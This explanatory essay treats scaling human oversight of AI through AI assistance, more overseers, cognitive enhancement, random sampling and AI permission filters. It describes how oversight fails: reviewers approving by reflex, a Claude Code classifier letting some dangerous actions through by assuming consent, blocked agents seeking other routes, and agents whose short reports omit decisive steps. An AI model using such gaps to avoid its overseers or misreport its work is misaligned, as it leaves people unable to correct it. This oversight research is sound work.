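# Raising human oversight capacity over AI: AI assistance, more overseers and cognitive enhancement

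## What does overseeing AI involve, and why might human attention run short?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people, called overseers, check what AI systems do and keep the power to correct, block or redirect it. Oversight capacity is the amount of AI work that people can judge carefully in a given time, and AI output is the volume of actions, decisions and text that AI systems produce in that time. Adding computers increases AI output but doesn't give overseers more time to review it.

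The owner of an online furniture shop might leave its daily running to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without waiting for instructions at each step. The agents pick suppliers, set prices, write advertisements and answer customers. The owner still approves plans before the agents act on them, such as a contract with a new sawmill. She checks results afterwards, such as whether a refund went to the right customer and whether furniture advertised as oak is made of oak. She also settles conflicts between values, where somebody has to choose even if the agents have every fact right. For example, the cheapest sawmill may have a bad safety record, or a stricter refund policy may raise profits mostly at the expense of customers who don't read the small print.

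This work remains when the agents have more freedom, but according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), the checking happens at different times. Someone must set the limits of the agents' authority before they start, the system must keep enough evidence for a person to notice trouble while they run, and someone must validate the result and repair side effects at the end. Short reports can also omit decisive steps. Suppose an agent contacted thirty sawmills, dropped every one that was slow to reply and signed with the cheapest of the rest. The line "new supplier signed, costs down 8%" leaves out that the agent excluded sawmills for replying slowly.

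### Volume, delay and quality

Volume is the number of cases overseers review. Delay is the time an agent waits for an answer. Quality is how reliably overseers catch what is wrong.

Suppose the owner can give the shop four hours of attention a day. If there are 40 decisions to judge, she can spend six minutes on each. If there are 4,000, she can spend 3.6 seconds on each, or six minutes on one in every hundred. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* describes this as a per-action oversight budget, meaning the human labour available for each action, which determines how subtle a fault the overseer can find. The essay also distinguishes a low volume of oversight from a long delay in providing it. An owner might judge every case by Friday and still be too late for an offer that lapsed on Wednesday. Agents sit idle while they wait for approval, and an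 AI that learns from human ratings as it works learns less well when those ratings arrive late.

Of the three, a decline in quality is the hardest to notice. Reviewing too little leaves a queue and reviewing too slowly brings complaints, but a careless approval looks the same as a careful one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their reviewers. Reviewers start to trust the automated output too much, tire of repeated requests and approve them by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills the job needs. These problems can develop long before anything visibly fails.

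More accurate AI helps less than one might expect, because the volume of work can grow faster than the error rate falls. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), AI triples the number of applications reaching a review agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by 50%. Human inspectors also miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so as errors become rarer, each remaining one may be harder to find.

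### Too difficult to judge, or too plentiful to read

Scalable oversight, the usual name for research on this subject, covers shortages of both human attention and human ability. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents a definition for each. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used the term to mean making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues later used it, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

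Some tasks in the furniture shop are too difficult for the owner, such as assessing a clause in a shipping contract that only a maritime lawyer would understand. Others are too numerous, such as settling four thousand refund requests that would each take her a few minutes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes a similar distinction. It classes mistakes that people make because they lack time, attention or care as tractable, and poor judgments that persist even with perfect information and extended time as fundamental.

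The distinction between being unable to judge an AI's action and being unable to afford to judge it blurs in extreme cases. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* concedes that some actions could be so subtle that judging one would cost more than a project's whole budget. Its main argument is that, in ordinary cases, a person could eventually understand any single action, but nobody can pay for that much investigation of every action. To understand an AI's bug fix in this sense, a programmer needs to know how good it is and whether it does harm, but not what the best possible fix would be.

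Making AI work easier to judge would not solve the problem of how much there is to check. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the term "amplified oversight" for techniques that help people judge work beyond their unaided ability. According to the paper, even if these techniques work, applying them to every action of a very powerful model would take too many resources. Occasional intensive checks would probably keep the average case safe but could still miss a rare, serious failure. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output. This slightly overstates the gap, since the essay on quantitative oversight had already described the problem, though it offered no tested method.

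### Why attention matters even if every AI obeys

It might seem that an obedient AI needs no watching. Two works help to show where that is true and where it fails.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers competition between people and AI systems that have goals of their own. If such systems control 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%, one might hope that people would end up directing about 99% of what happens afterwards. Jessica Taylor had offered a symmetry argument for this. If the people are divided into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, no competitor has an edge, so each should finish with an equal share. The argument requires the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that whatever strategy the AI uses to gain influence, a human group of similar size can use a matching one. The influence must be flexible,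 meaning that the group can spend it later on whatever it then decides it wants.

Human attention enters this argument only indirectly, since nothing in it requires a person to watch the work. In a discussion with readers of the essay, Christiano gave the example of telling an AI to make money for its user and ensure that the user stays in control of the company and its profits. The user can then decide later what the money is for. Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't, especially when unaligned rivals can exploit those mistakes. Christiano answered that the AI should serve the preferences its user would hold on reflection, and that it could estimate which resources are useful as well as any rival could. Wei Dai suspected that "preferences" had two meanings here, a narrow one in the argument for safety and a broad one in the argument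 for competitiveness.

A furniture shop owner who wants only growth can say so once and leave. An owner who wants a shop she would endorse cannot put that into a single instruction, because she has not yet faced most of the decisions it will involve. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a comment on Christiano's essay, makes the general point that only some values require living people to work out what the resources should eventually go to.

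The second owner also can't always postpone her judgment until the profits are in, because the injuries at the sawmill happen while the profits are being made. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith noted that the most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering or exploitation, and that agents may gain an advantage by never stopping to think about this.

How many decisions the owner must make depends on how often something new comes up. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts the human effort of specifying a task at roughly ν × E, where E is the number of decisions in the task and ν is the share of what the person wants that the agent cannot infer from their shared context. If ν is 2%, the owner must make 80 of every 4,000 daily decisions, or 800 of 40,000. This effort grows in proportion to E unless ν keeps shrinking towards zero. In the same model, the effort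 of checking also grows with E. Checking takes less effort when the person trusts the agent more, but learning how much trust is right takes experience in proportion to E.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. AI that replaces those people weakens both sources of human influence. Even if every AI follows its local instructions, these systems as a whole can drift away from what people want.

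Kulveit and colleagues briefly argue that close oversight of AI labour may fail because the labour will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. They think companies that keep strict human oversight will probably lose ground to companies that give it up, and that where people review a government's AI-made decisions, the review may depend on more AI. These predictions are based on incentives, not measurements. They also expect laws that mandate human oversight to be mostly a stopgap, since the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

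Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, finds the economic part of the disempowerment argument unconvincing. He argues that people will still own capital and receive income from it, and that an owner can stay competitive by letting her AIs make money with no oversight. He also asks why handing decisions to a well-aligned AI should count as a loss, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. He worries more about misaligned AI and about a few people concentrating power. His economic argument is a good answer to the claim that owners as a class must lose their wealth. It is less useful for the second shop, where the outcome would depend on how well the agents had guessed what the owner would have said. Davidson's remedy is truthful AI that tells people what is in their interest, but people would still need to spend attention on its explanations.

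### Three proposals for enlarging human capacity

One proposal is AI assistance, in which an AI gives an overseer material before she judges, such as a summary, evidence, a critique or a suggested answer. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind pair this assistance with a method that combines separate human and AI judgments according to which is likely to be more reliable on a given case. That method resembles routing, which means deciding which cases go to a person and which an AI settles. In AI debate, two AIs argue about an answer and a person judges a small part of the dispute.

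Another option is to find more overseers. The shop owner could hire reviewers or spread small checks across many people. For the refund policy, she might convene a citizen panel, in which ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, learn about a question, discuss it and recommend a decision. Kulveit and colleagues' suggestions include faster and more representative democratic processes.

Cognitive enhancement would use drugs, devices or genetic means to raise an overseer's mental speed, attention or ability. If she could read twice as fast with the same care, her capacity would double without new staff or an AI adviser.

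### Two tests and the correction rate

For each proposal, we can ask whether the amount of AI work people can check keeps growing as AI output grows, and whether outcomes still depend on human judgment or on the judgment of the AI that assists people.

Growth in AI work can overtake any single improvement in oversight, however large. A tool that made the shop owner ten times faster would let her give 400 decisions the six minutes of care she now gives 40, but the agents could pass 400 within the year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models AI labour as an industrial process that can expand without limit and human oversight as one that cannot, so the share of work that people can verify falls towards zero. In the same model, if AI checkers fill the gap but share blind spots with the AI they check, the measured share of verified work can hold steady while real reliability falls.

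That trap is one way to cause a transfer of judgment, in which people still formally decide but outcomes follow the AI's assessment. This can happen even when a person signs off on every decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that when software teams report that large amounts of AI-written code go through human review, the figure doesn't show whether the review changed any verdicts. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, treats human oversight as one more check whose reliability somebody has to establish.

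One way to do that is to measure the correction rate, which is the share of an AI's wrong answers for which the person reaches the right one. In the made-up table below, three overseers each judge the same 100 cases after seeing the AI's answer, which is right in 90 of them.

| | Approves everything | Checks with care | Distrusts the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right, of the 90 cases the AI gets right | 90 | 88 | 75 |
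| Person right, of the 10 cases the AI gets wrong | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 94% | 83% |
| Correction rate | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The overseer who approves everything scores 90% but contributes nothing. The distrustful overseer has the highest correction rate but the worst results, because she overturns 15 correct answers while fixing 8 wrong ones. The correction rate therefore means little without the row for cases the AI gets right. The careful overseer misses four errors. If she would have judged three of them correctly on her own, those three are over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer when one's own judgment would have been right. The fourth was too hard for her.

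Better AI makes the rate harder to estimate. An AI that is right 99.9% of the time makes only ten errors in 10,000 cases, and someone has to know the correct answer to all 10,000 to identify them.

When values conflict, there may be no correct answers to check an AI against. Bridgers and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, so some human input will always be needed, however capable AI becomes. A commenter on their post accepted this definition but disputed that people would always have to be consulted, because an AI good enough at prediction could forecast what a committee of people would say about its proposal and treat the forecast as their feedback.

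## How quickly does human checking fall behind AI output?

The furniture shop owner can judge 40 decisions a day, and that limit is the product of four numbers. If C is the number of cases that a group of overseers can judge carefully in a day, then

C = N × h × r × m

Here N is the number of overseers, h is the number of attentive hours each gives per day, r is the number of cases one person judges per hour without tools, and m is the factor by which tools multiply that rate. The owner works alone (N = 1) for four attentive hours a day (h = 4), takes six minutes per case (r = 10) and has no tools (m = 1), so C is 40.

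AI assistance would raise m, hiring would raise N, and cognitive enhancement would raise r and perhaps h. Because the four numbers multiply, doubling the overseers and tripling their speed with AI tools could let them judge six times as many cases. The equation assumes that every case gets the same care. If overseers skim, r rises, but the result no longer measures oversight capacity.

### What a one-time gain buys

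If AI output doubles every d months, then after t months it is 2^(t/d) times its starting level. Suppose that overseers can just keep up today, and a new tool multiplies their capacity by k. They fall behind again once output has also grown by a factor of k, which happens when 2^(t/d) = k. Solving for t gives

t = d × log₂(k)

where log₂(k) is the number of doublings it takes to grow by a factor of k. If output doubles every six months, doubling capacity buys six months. A tenfold gain is about 3.3 doublings and buys 20 months, and a hundredfold gain buys 40.

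Each gain in checking capacity delays the point at which an overseer falls behind, and the delays add together. With the same doubling time, twice the staff and a tenfold better tool give a combined delay of 26 months. These gains help less if the overseer is already behind. If the shop owner can check only one decision in a hundred, a hundredfold gain lets her check them all, but her coverage immediately starts to fall again.

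Human checking capacity can keep growing and still fall behind AI output. If capacity doubles every 12 months while output doubles every six, the share of output that people can check halves every year. The share holds steady only if capacity grows as fast as output.

### How fast output grows in practice

Some of the most detailed figures come from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study of its own workforce by the company that develops the Claude models. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the study found engineers' commits, the saved changes they make to a codebase, rose fivefold in six months, which means they doubled every 2.6 months. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts commits per engineer at 5.1 times the December 2025 level. If the count ran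 until August, the doubling time was closer to 3.4 months.

A comparison over a longer period gives a slower rate. Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026), an index page on Anthropic's coding agent, cites Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock market listing. According to the filing, the average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. That is one doubling every 4.6 months from the middle of 2024 to the middle of that quarter.

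The table shows how many extra months a one-time gain in capacity would provide at the six-month rate used above and at a slower rate.

| Gain in capacity | Output doubles every 2.6 months | Every 4.6 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3 | 5 | 6 | 12 |
| Tenfold | 9 | 15 | 20 | 40 |
| Hundredfold | 17 | 31 | 40 | 80 |

These rates come from a company that builds coding agents and uses them heavily, so they probably overstate growth elsewhere. Lines of code are also a poor measure of how much there is to judge, since a thousand new lines may involve one real decision or fifty. Growth was uneven even within coding. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Claude Code's median stretch of work without human intervention stayed at around 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile rose from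 under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

On the other hand, both code figures are per engineer, so they already account for hiring. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, Anthropic tripled in size within a year, which is about as fast as any large employer could raise N. Output per engineer still rose, because each new engineer runs agents too.

### Could people simply read it all?

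Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents write. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the results by department. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and 0.75 words per token, the unit of text that a language model handles. Reading a week's output from one person's agents would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal, policy and trust, and 43 in finance and accounting. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours, more than twice the 168 hours in a week.

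That is about 6.4 million words a week for each engineer. Someone who reads attentively for four hours a day, five days a week, would get through just under 5% of it. A tool that let her take in ten times as much text with the same care would raise that to 47%. These figures count only reading time, and judging the text would take longer.

The same arithmetic works for the whole world. If three billion working adults, a round number, each read AI output for four hours a day on 20 days a month, together they could read 3.6 quadrillion words, or 4.8 quadrillion tokens, a month. If a hypothetical AI provider's models wrote one quadrillion tokens a month, reading them all would take about a fifth of that capacity. If the provider's output doubled every six months, it would reach the full capacity in just under 14 months. Counting all the tokens the models process would overstate the reading required,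 because that count includes the text that people and programs feed into them.

People may not need to read everything an AI writes. Much of a coding agent's output is intermediate work, such as commands and failed attempts, that matters only if it leads to a bad result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A typical prompt led to around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take roughly ten minutes to read. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. These percentages are approximate because an AI classifier sorted the decisions, but they suggest that users can steer a session without following each step.

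Experts are best able to check AI output, but they also get more of it to check from each prompt. In the same sessions, a typical expert prompt produced 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 for a novice's.

Some evidence suggests that output can grow this much without an obvious fall in quality. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a study of Anthropic's workforce, compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. It reports that engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code, but acknowledges that the engineers had not adopted agents at random. A more basic problem is that people reverse code after they notice something wrong with it, so code that nobody has looked at closely could score well on this measure.

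### When a check costs more than it is worth

Even an overseer with hours to spare may decide that a check is too expensive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu compare what it costs to automate a task with what it costs to verify the result. For a given task, the cost to automate is

c_A = H / (K_C × (A + K_IP))

where H measures how complicated the task is, K_C is the available computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is a company's private knowledge. Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating every task. The cost to verify is

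c_H = w × t_fb / S

where w is the checker's wage, t_fb is the time it takes for the truth about the outcome to emerge, and S is the checker's experience. Computing power doesn't appear in this equation. If the shop's agents list a table at a tenth of its proper price, the mistake shows up within hours, but a bad contract with a sawmill may take two years to reveal itself.

Experience helps because a seasoned buyer can foresee some of what will happen in those two years, but she also charges more. If she needs half as long as a beginner but earns three times as much per hour, her check costs 50% more.

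In the model, it pays to automate a task when c_A is below the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. It pays to check the result when c_H is below a budget B, which is the most that the check is worth. Suppose the shop's work consists of ten kinds of task, and AI then becomes much cheaper while the cost of checking stays the same:

| Kinds of task, out of ten | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
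| AI does it for less than a person | 4 | 9 |
| The owner can afford to check it | 6 | 6 |
| Both | 3 | 5 |
| AI does it for less, but the owner can't afford to check it | 1 | 4 |

The measurability gap is the economists' term for the first row minus the second. Here it grows from −2 to 3. The gap is a rough guide to the danger, because the shop had one kind of unchecked AI work even when it was negative.

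Checked AI work also grew in this example, from three kinds of task to five, and it could reach six. On these equations alone, cheaper AI raises the amount of checked work, up to a ceiling. The fall towards zero in the economists' larger model comes from the volume of AI labour. A task can be worth checking at today's wage and still go unchecked because there aren't enough human hours. That shortage would then push up wages, which raises c_H and lowers the ceiling.

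The model's treatment of time is open to question. It counts the whole wait until the outcome is known as a cost, because the checker is liable until then. That may be a fair way to account for risk, but it doesn't measure how much attention checking takes. Reviewing the sawmill contract might take the owner one afternoon, whether its flaws appear in two months or two years. Hiring more reviewers wouldn't shorten that wait.

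The verification equation also has no separate term for tools that help the checker. Better records or a good simulation could help the checker find a problem earlier, which would reduce t_fb. The economists recommend investing in such tools and in human augmentation, so they don't regard the gap as fixed.

The model's definition of human verification also makes it scarce almost by construction. The model counts a check as execution once a machine can measure it, as with a software test, so human verification covers only what machines cannot yet measure. The definition doesn't determine whether that is half of all checks or one in ten thousand.

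### Why human effort may grow with the work

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang counts three other kinds of human effort besides the ν × E of specifying a task:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Here H is total human effort, E is the number of decisions, and ν is the share of decisions the agent cannot guess. The other three terms are the effort per decision needed to check the work, correct it and break it into pieces. Better agents shrink the numbers in the brackets, but as long as their sum stays above zero, twice as many decisions take twice the human effort.

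Liang compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a program that has to run in sequence limits how much extra processors can speed it up. If 2% of the shop's decisions need the owner, even perfect agents can't cut her work below 2% of what it would be without them.

In Liang's simulations, a more capable agent that corrected many of its own mistakes cut human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36 units, with the share of novel decisions held at 30%. In the capacity equation, that would raise capacity 2.3 times, a gain that output growth would offset in about seven months if output doubles every six. Effort remained proportional to the size of the task, but the setup almost guarantees this result because it assigns human effort to every decision. The paper describes the step to proportional effort as essentially bookkeeping.

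To hold human effort steady while E doubles every six months, the sum in the brackets would have to halve every six months. A calculation in the paper suggests one way part of it might. Suppose a person checks just often enough to keep at least an 80% chance that every step since the last check has succeeded. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, she must check every 4 steps. At 99% she must check every 22 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. A job of 4,000 steps would then need 1,000, about 180 or about 18 checks, respectively.

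Each extra nine of reliability thus saves about as much checking as a tenfold gain in capacity. The paper stresses that every nine takes roughly the same engineering effort and gives this as a reason to expect the checking burden to ease slowly. But if developers added a nine every 20 months, the amount of this kind of checking would stay level even as output doubled every six months. This assumes that errors are independent, but an agent that misreads "oak" as "oak-coloured" at the start may get every later step wrong in the same way.

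Liang lists the model's assumptions and says what would follow if each failed. One assumption is that decisions are independent, but in practice the owner can settle hundreds of them with a standing rule, such as never buying from a mill that has had a serious injury in the past year. Liang argues that such rules cut effort, possibly by a large factor, but that effort would still grow almost in proportion to the work. Liang doesn't prove this, and how well rules scale probably depends on how often cases come up that they don't fit.

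The model also assumes that agents don't learn during a task. If they did, and the novel share fell in inverse proportion to the time already spent, the effort of specifying the work would grow only with the logarithm of its size. Ten times the work would then add a fixed amount of effort instead of multiplying it by ten. Liang considers this the most likely way for the model to fail, but knew of no system that learned this way as of March 2026.

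The assumption that a person must inspect a fixed fraction of the output looks weaker. Software tests and formal proofs can replace much of the inspection, as the paper acknowledges, but someone still has to say what the software should do. Inspecting a fixed fraction also makes more sense for finding each bad case than for estimating how common bad cases are, because a random sample of fixed size can provide that estimate.

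Some tasks may need almost no human effort. The paper gives the example of telling an agent to take $10,000 and build an app that earns $100,000 a year. A person could give that instruction in one sentence and check the result with one look at the accounts. Liang replies that most people discover further preferences once they see the proposals. They might reject an app that is legally dubious or that will collapse after six months. So ν depends on how much a person cares how her goal is reached, as well as on how good the agent is.

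Adding people also helps less in this model than in the capacity equation, where doubling N doubles C. Colleagues have to keep their intentions consistent and fit their agents' work together, and faster agents give them more to fit together. With Liang's illustrative parameters, the team size that finishes a large job soonest falls from 100 people without AI to 18 when agents make each person ten times as productive. A shop whose reviewers each handle unrelated refunds would have much less to coordinate.

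### How long can people stay alert?

The capacity equation is wrong to treat an overseer's fourth hour as equal to her first. Psychologists have long known that vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines over time. In the 1940s Norman Mackworth asked people to watch the hand of a clock-like dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began to miss more of the jumps within the first half-hour.

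Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns fatigue into a simple formula for people who approve the actions of AI agents. A reviewer is fully reliable for her first L reviews. After that, the chance that she judges a case properly drops by two percentage points with each further review, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

reliability of review number n = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − L))

With L = 25, a reviewer judges the first 25 cases perfectly, but her reliability falls to 60% by the 45th case and to 20% from the 65th on. If she reviews 100 cases, she will properly judge about 56 of them on average. Four fresh reviewers with 25 cases each would judge all 100 properly. By this formula, extra overseers add more than hours of review, because sharing the cases also keeps each person's workload below the point where reliability starts to fall.

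Turan assumed the shape of this curve and did not fit it to data on people. Real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, and the formula has no term for recovery after a break. The curve's general direction is plausible, though. In an experiment that Hyrax describes, people blocked about 17% of an AI agent's dangerous commands early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

An overseer's attention may lapse because of tiredness, or because the overseer decides that looking closely is a waste of effort. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested the second possibility in a field experiment with recruiters, and the HBS AI Institute quotes his warning that workers may mindlessly follow an AI's recommendations if the AI seems too good. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes the writer Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, in which 181 professional recruiters judged the mathematical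 ability of 44 job applicants. By that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than recruiters with a low-quality one.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that paying people to stay alert becomes more expensive as AI improves, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Suppose a careful check takes a reviewer $2 worth of effort and always catches an error, and her employer pays her a bonus whenever the final answer is right. If the AI was right, she earns the bonus without checking. Her effort makes a difference only when the AI is wrong, so as errors become rarer, the bonus must grow to make checking worth her while.

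If the AI errs in one case in ten, the bonus must be at least $20 per case to make checking worthwhile for the reviewer. The minimum rises to $200 at one error in a hundred and $2,000 at one in a thousand. An employer may reasonably decide to drop the reviewer and accept the occasional failure. Knowledge at Wharton mentions other responses, such as delaying the new AI or preferring a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

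The paradox is strongest when employers can't observe effort and errors are unpredictable. An employer could reward attention directly by planting known mistakes and paying reviewers for finding them, though the planted cases would use up some of that attention. Reviewers would also know where to look if an AI were reliably strong at some tasks and reliably weak at others.

Bastani and Cachon's result is about whether people use the capacity they have. Paying them to use it doesn't add hours, so an organisation could solve the incentive problem completely and still leave each engineer with 424 hours of reading.

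### Managing agents takes attention too

Supervising AI agents has become a noticeable part of work at Anthropic. Wilmers and colleagues use the term "meta-work" for activities such as building tools that make agents' work visible and monitoring the agents' progress. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions with Claude. The share was highest in the infrastructure group, at 29%, according to Hochstein. His examples from the study include writing instructions for runs that involve several agents, giving agents performance reviews and having one agent check another's output.

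The 22% is a share of sessions, not the share of working hours that employees spend managing agents. Not all of it is a loss to oversight, either. An engineer who builds a good monitoring tool uses some attention now to raise m later. An engineer who has one agent review another may also raise m, or may hand over the judgment itself.

Managing agents seems to be rarer outside the company. Testing code and directing other agents or automated pipelines together made up 5% of the sessions in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. The two studies sorted sessions differently, so the 5% and 22% figures are only roughly comparable.

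By August 2026, agents working directly with Anthropic's employees were logging six hours for every hour the employees worked. Waiting for human input took up 80% of the elapsed time in sessions, and Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention has become the bottleneck for what agents can produce. The waiting time is evidence of delay, but not much evidence of how well people judged the cases they reached. Hochstein points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. Making an agent wait overnight for a careful answer may be less of a problem than giving it a careless one immediately.

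The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, partly because the company had grown. Among technical staff who don't manage people, the rise was 16%. If the extra meetings leave less time for checking, h falls while output rises.

Some of the remaining attention goes to the wrong requests. One engineer in the study compared the agents to children who report an unopened juice box with the same alarm as a bleeding finger. Some employees have responded by building an agent to sort the other agents' requests.

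## Can AI decide which cases a person needs to see?

An agent that sorts the other agents' requests determines which ones people look at. The furniture shop owner could use one to pick the 40 decisions she has time to judge out of the 4,000 her agents make each day. She could also draw the 40 at random, or stop judging most decisions one by one and instead set rules for the agents and approve their plans.

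### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose the owner checks n random decisions and finds nothing wrong. If a share p of all decisions is faulty, the probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n. The highest fault rate she can't rule out with 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for small p the answer is

p ≈ 3 / n

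In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule to surgeons, because a surgeon who has never seen a certain complication may not have operated often enough to encounter it. The table applies the rule to the owner, who judges 40 cases a day.

| Fault rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | Time at 40 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
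| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7.5 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 205 years |

A sample of 300 with no faults puts the fault rate below about 1% whether the agents made 4,000 decisions or four billion, because the formula doesn't include the total number of decisions. This kind of checking can therefore keep pace with any growth in output. But the number of faults still grows with output. A 1% rate means 40 bad decisions a day at today's volume and 400 at ten times that volume. If the owner wants to cap the number of faults instead of the rate, her sample has to grow as fast as the output.

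The formula also assumes that she recognises every fault she looks at. If she catches only half of them, 300 clean cases rule out a fault rate of 2%, not 1%. The result holds only for the agents she sampled, so she has to start again after a software update.

Random sampling is close to useless for catching rare disasters. A fault that occurs once in a million decisions would hit the shop about every 250 days, and an owner who checks 1% of decisions has a 1% chance of checking the faulty one. If she checks after the decision has been carried out, she may find the fault too late. She needs to either limit what the agents can do or check the decisions most likely to cause a disaster. Suppose only 1% of decisions, such as signing contracts and moving large sums, could ruin the shop. A one-in-a-million fault is then a one-in-10,000 fault within that group, so she could rule it out with 30,000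 clean cases instead of three million. This works only if she is right that the other 99% can't ruin the shop.

### How an AI filter works

An AI filter guesses whether a person needs to see each case. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that replaces most of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without a check. A separate AI model, called a classifier, allows or blocks most other actions, such as running commands or sending data elsewhere.

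The classifier makes a quick first pass that errs towards blocking, then a slower second pass that reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 ordinary actions by agents that Anthropic employees used, the second pass cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. It also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% figure comes from 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 10% and 30%.

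Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that they can't influence the classifier into a bad decision. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In the furniture shop, this would happen if the owner said "sort out the late orders", the agent cancelled them all, and the classifier treated the owner's instruction as consent.

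This filter settles most doubtful cases itself instead of passing them to a person. A blocked agent looks for another way to do the job, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes something closer to routing, a prototype built by an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro. It approved routine actions about 90% of the time and sent anything sensitive to a colleague. If people see only a tenth of the cases, the same number of people can oversee ten times as many. If AI output doubles every six months, that gain lasts about 20 months.

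Both kinds of filter depend on what information the AI receives. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and recompiles a program. A separate file defines what "clean" means, so the command deletes only the build files in one project but deletes the source code and its history in another. A filter that reads only the command gets the same input both times, and so does a person who sees only the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that approval prompts show commands instead of their effects on files, and that a stream of such prompts pushes users to allow everything.

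Wu and colleagues' solution runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, gives an AI approver a short report of what changed, and undoes the changes if the approver objects. They tested this on tasks in which a harmless-looking command ran a tool with hidden destructive code. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks, compared with at least 35.3% under each of six existing systems. The method blocked only 1% of otherwise identical tasks in which the tool was safe. But it only works for actions that a computer can rehearse and reverse, so the shop's agents couldn't use it to test signing a contract with a sawmill.

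### Anthropic's comparison of people with the filter

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) provides the fullest comparison of such a filter with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands.

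Anthropic's totals also imply how the two sets of verdicts overlapped:

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the filter missed, or about 5%. They would have caught about 16 if human and AI errors had been unrelated, so the commands that got past the filter seem to have been harder for people as well. Blocking a command whenever either the person or the filter flagged it would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the filter alone.

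In this experiment, the human catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% over a long session, while the filter's block rate stayed flat. A low catch rate would also weaken a random audit. If reviewers recognise only 13.6% of faults, 300 reviews that find no faults can only rule out fault rates above about 7%, rather than 1%.

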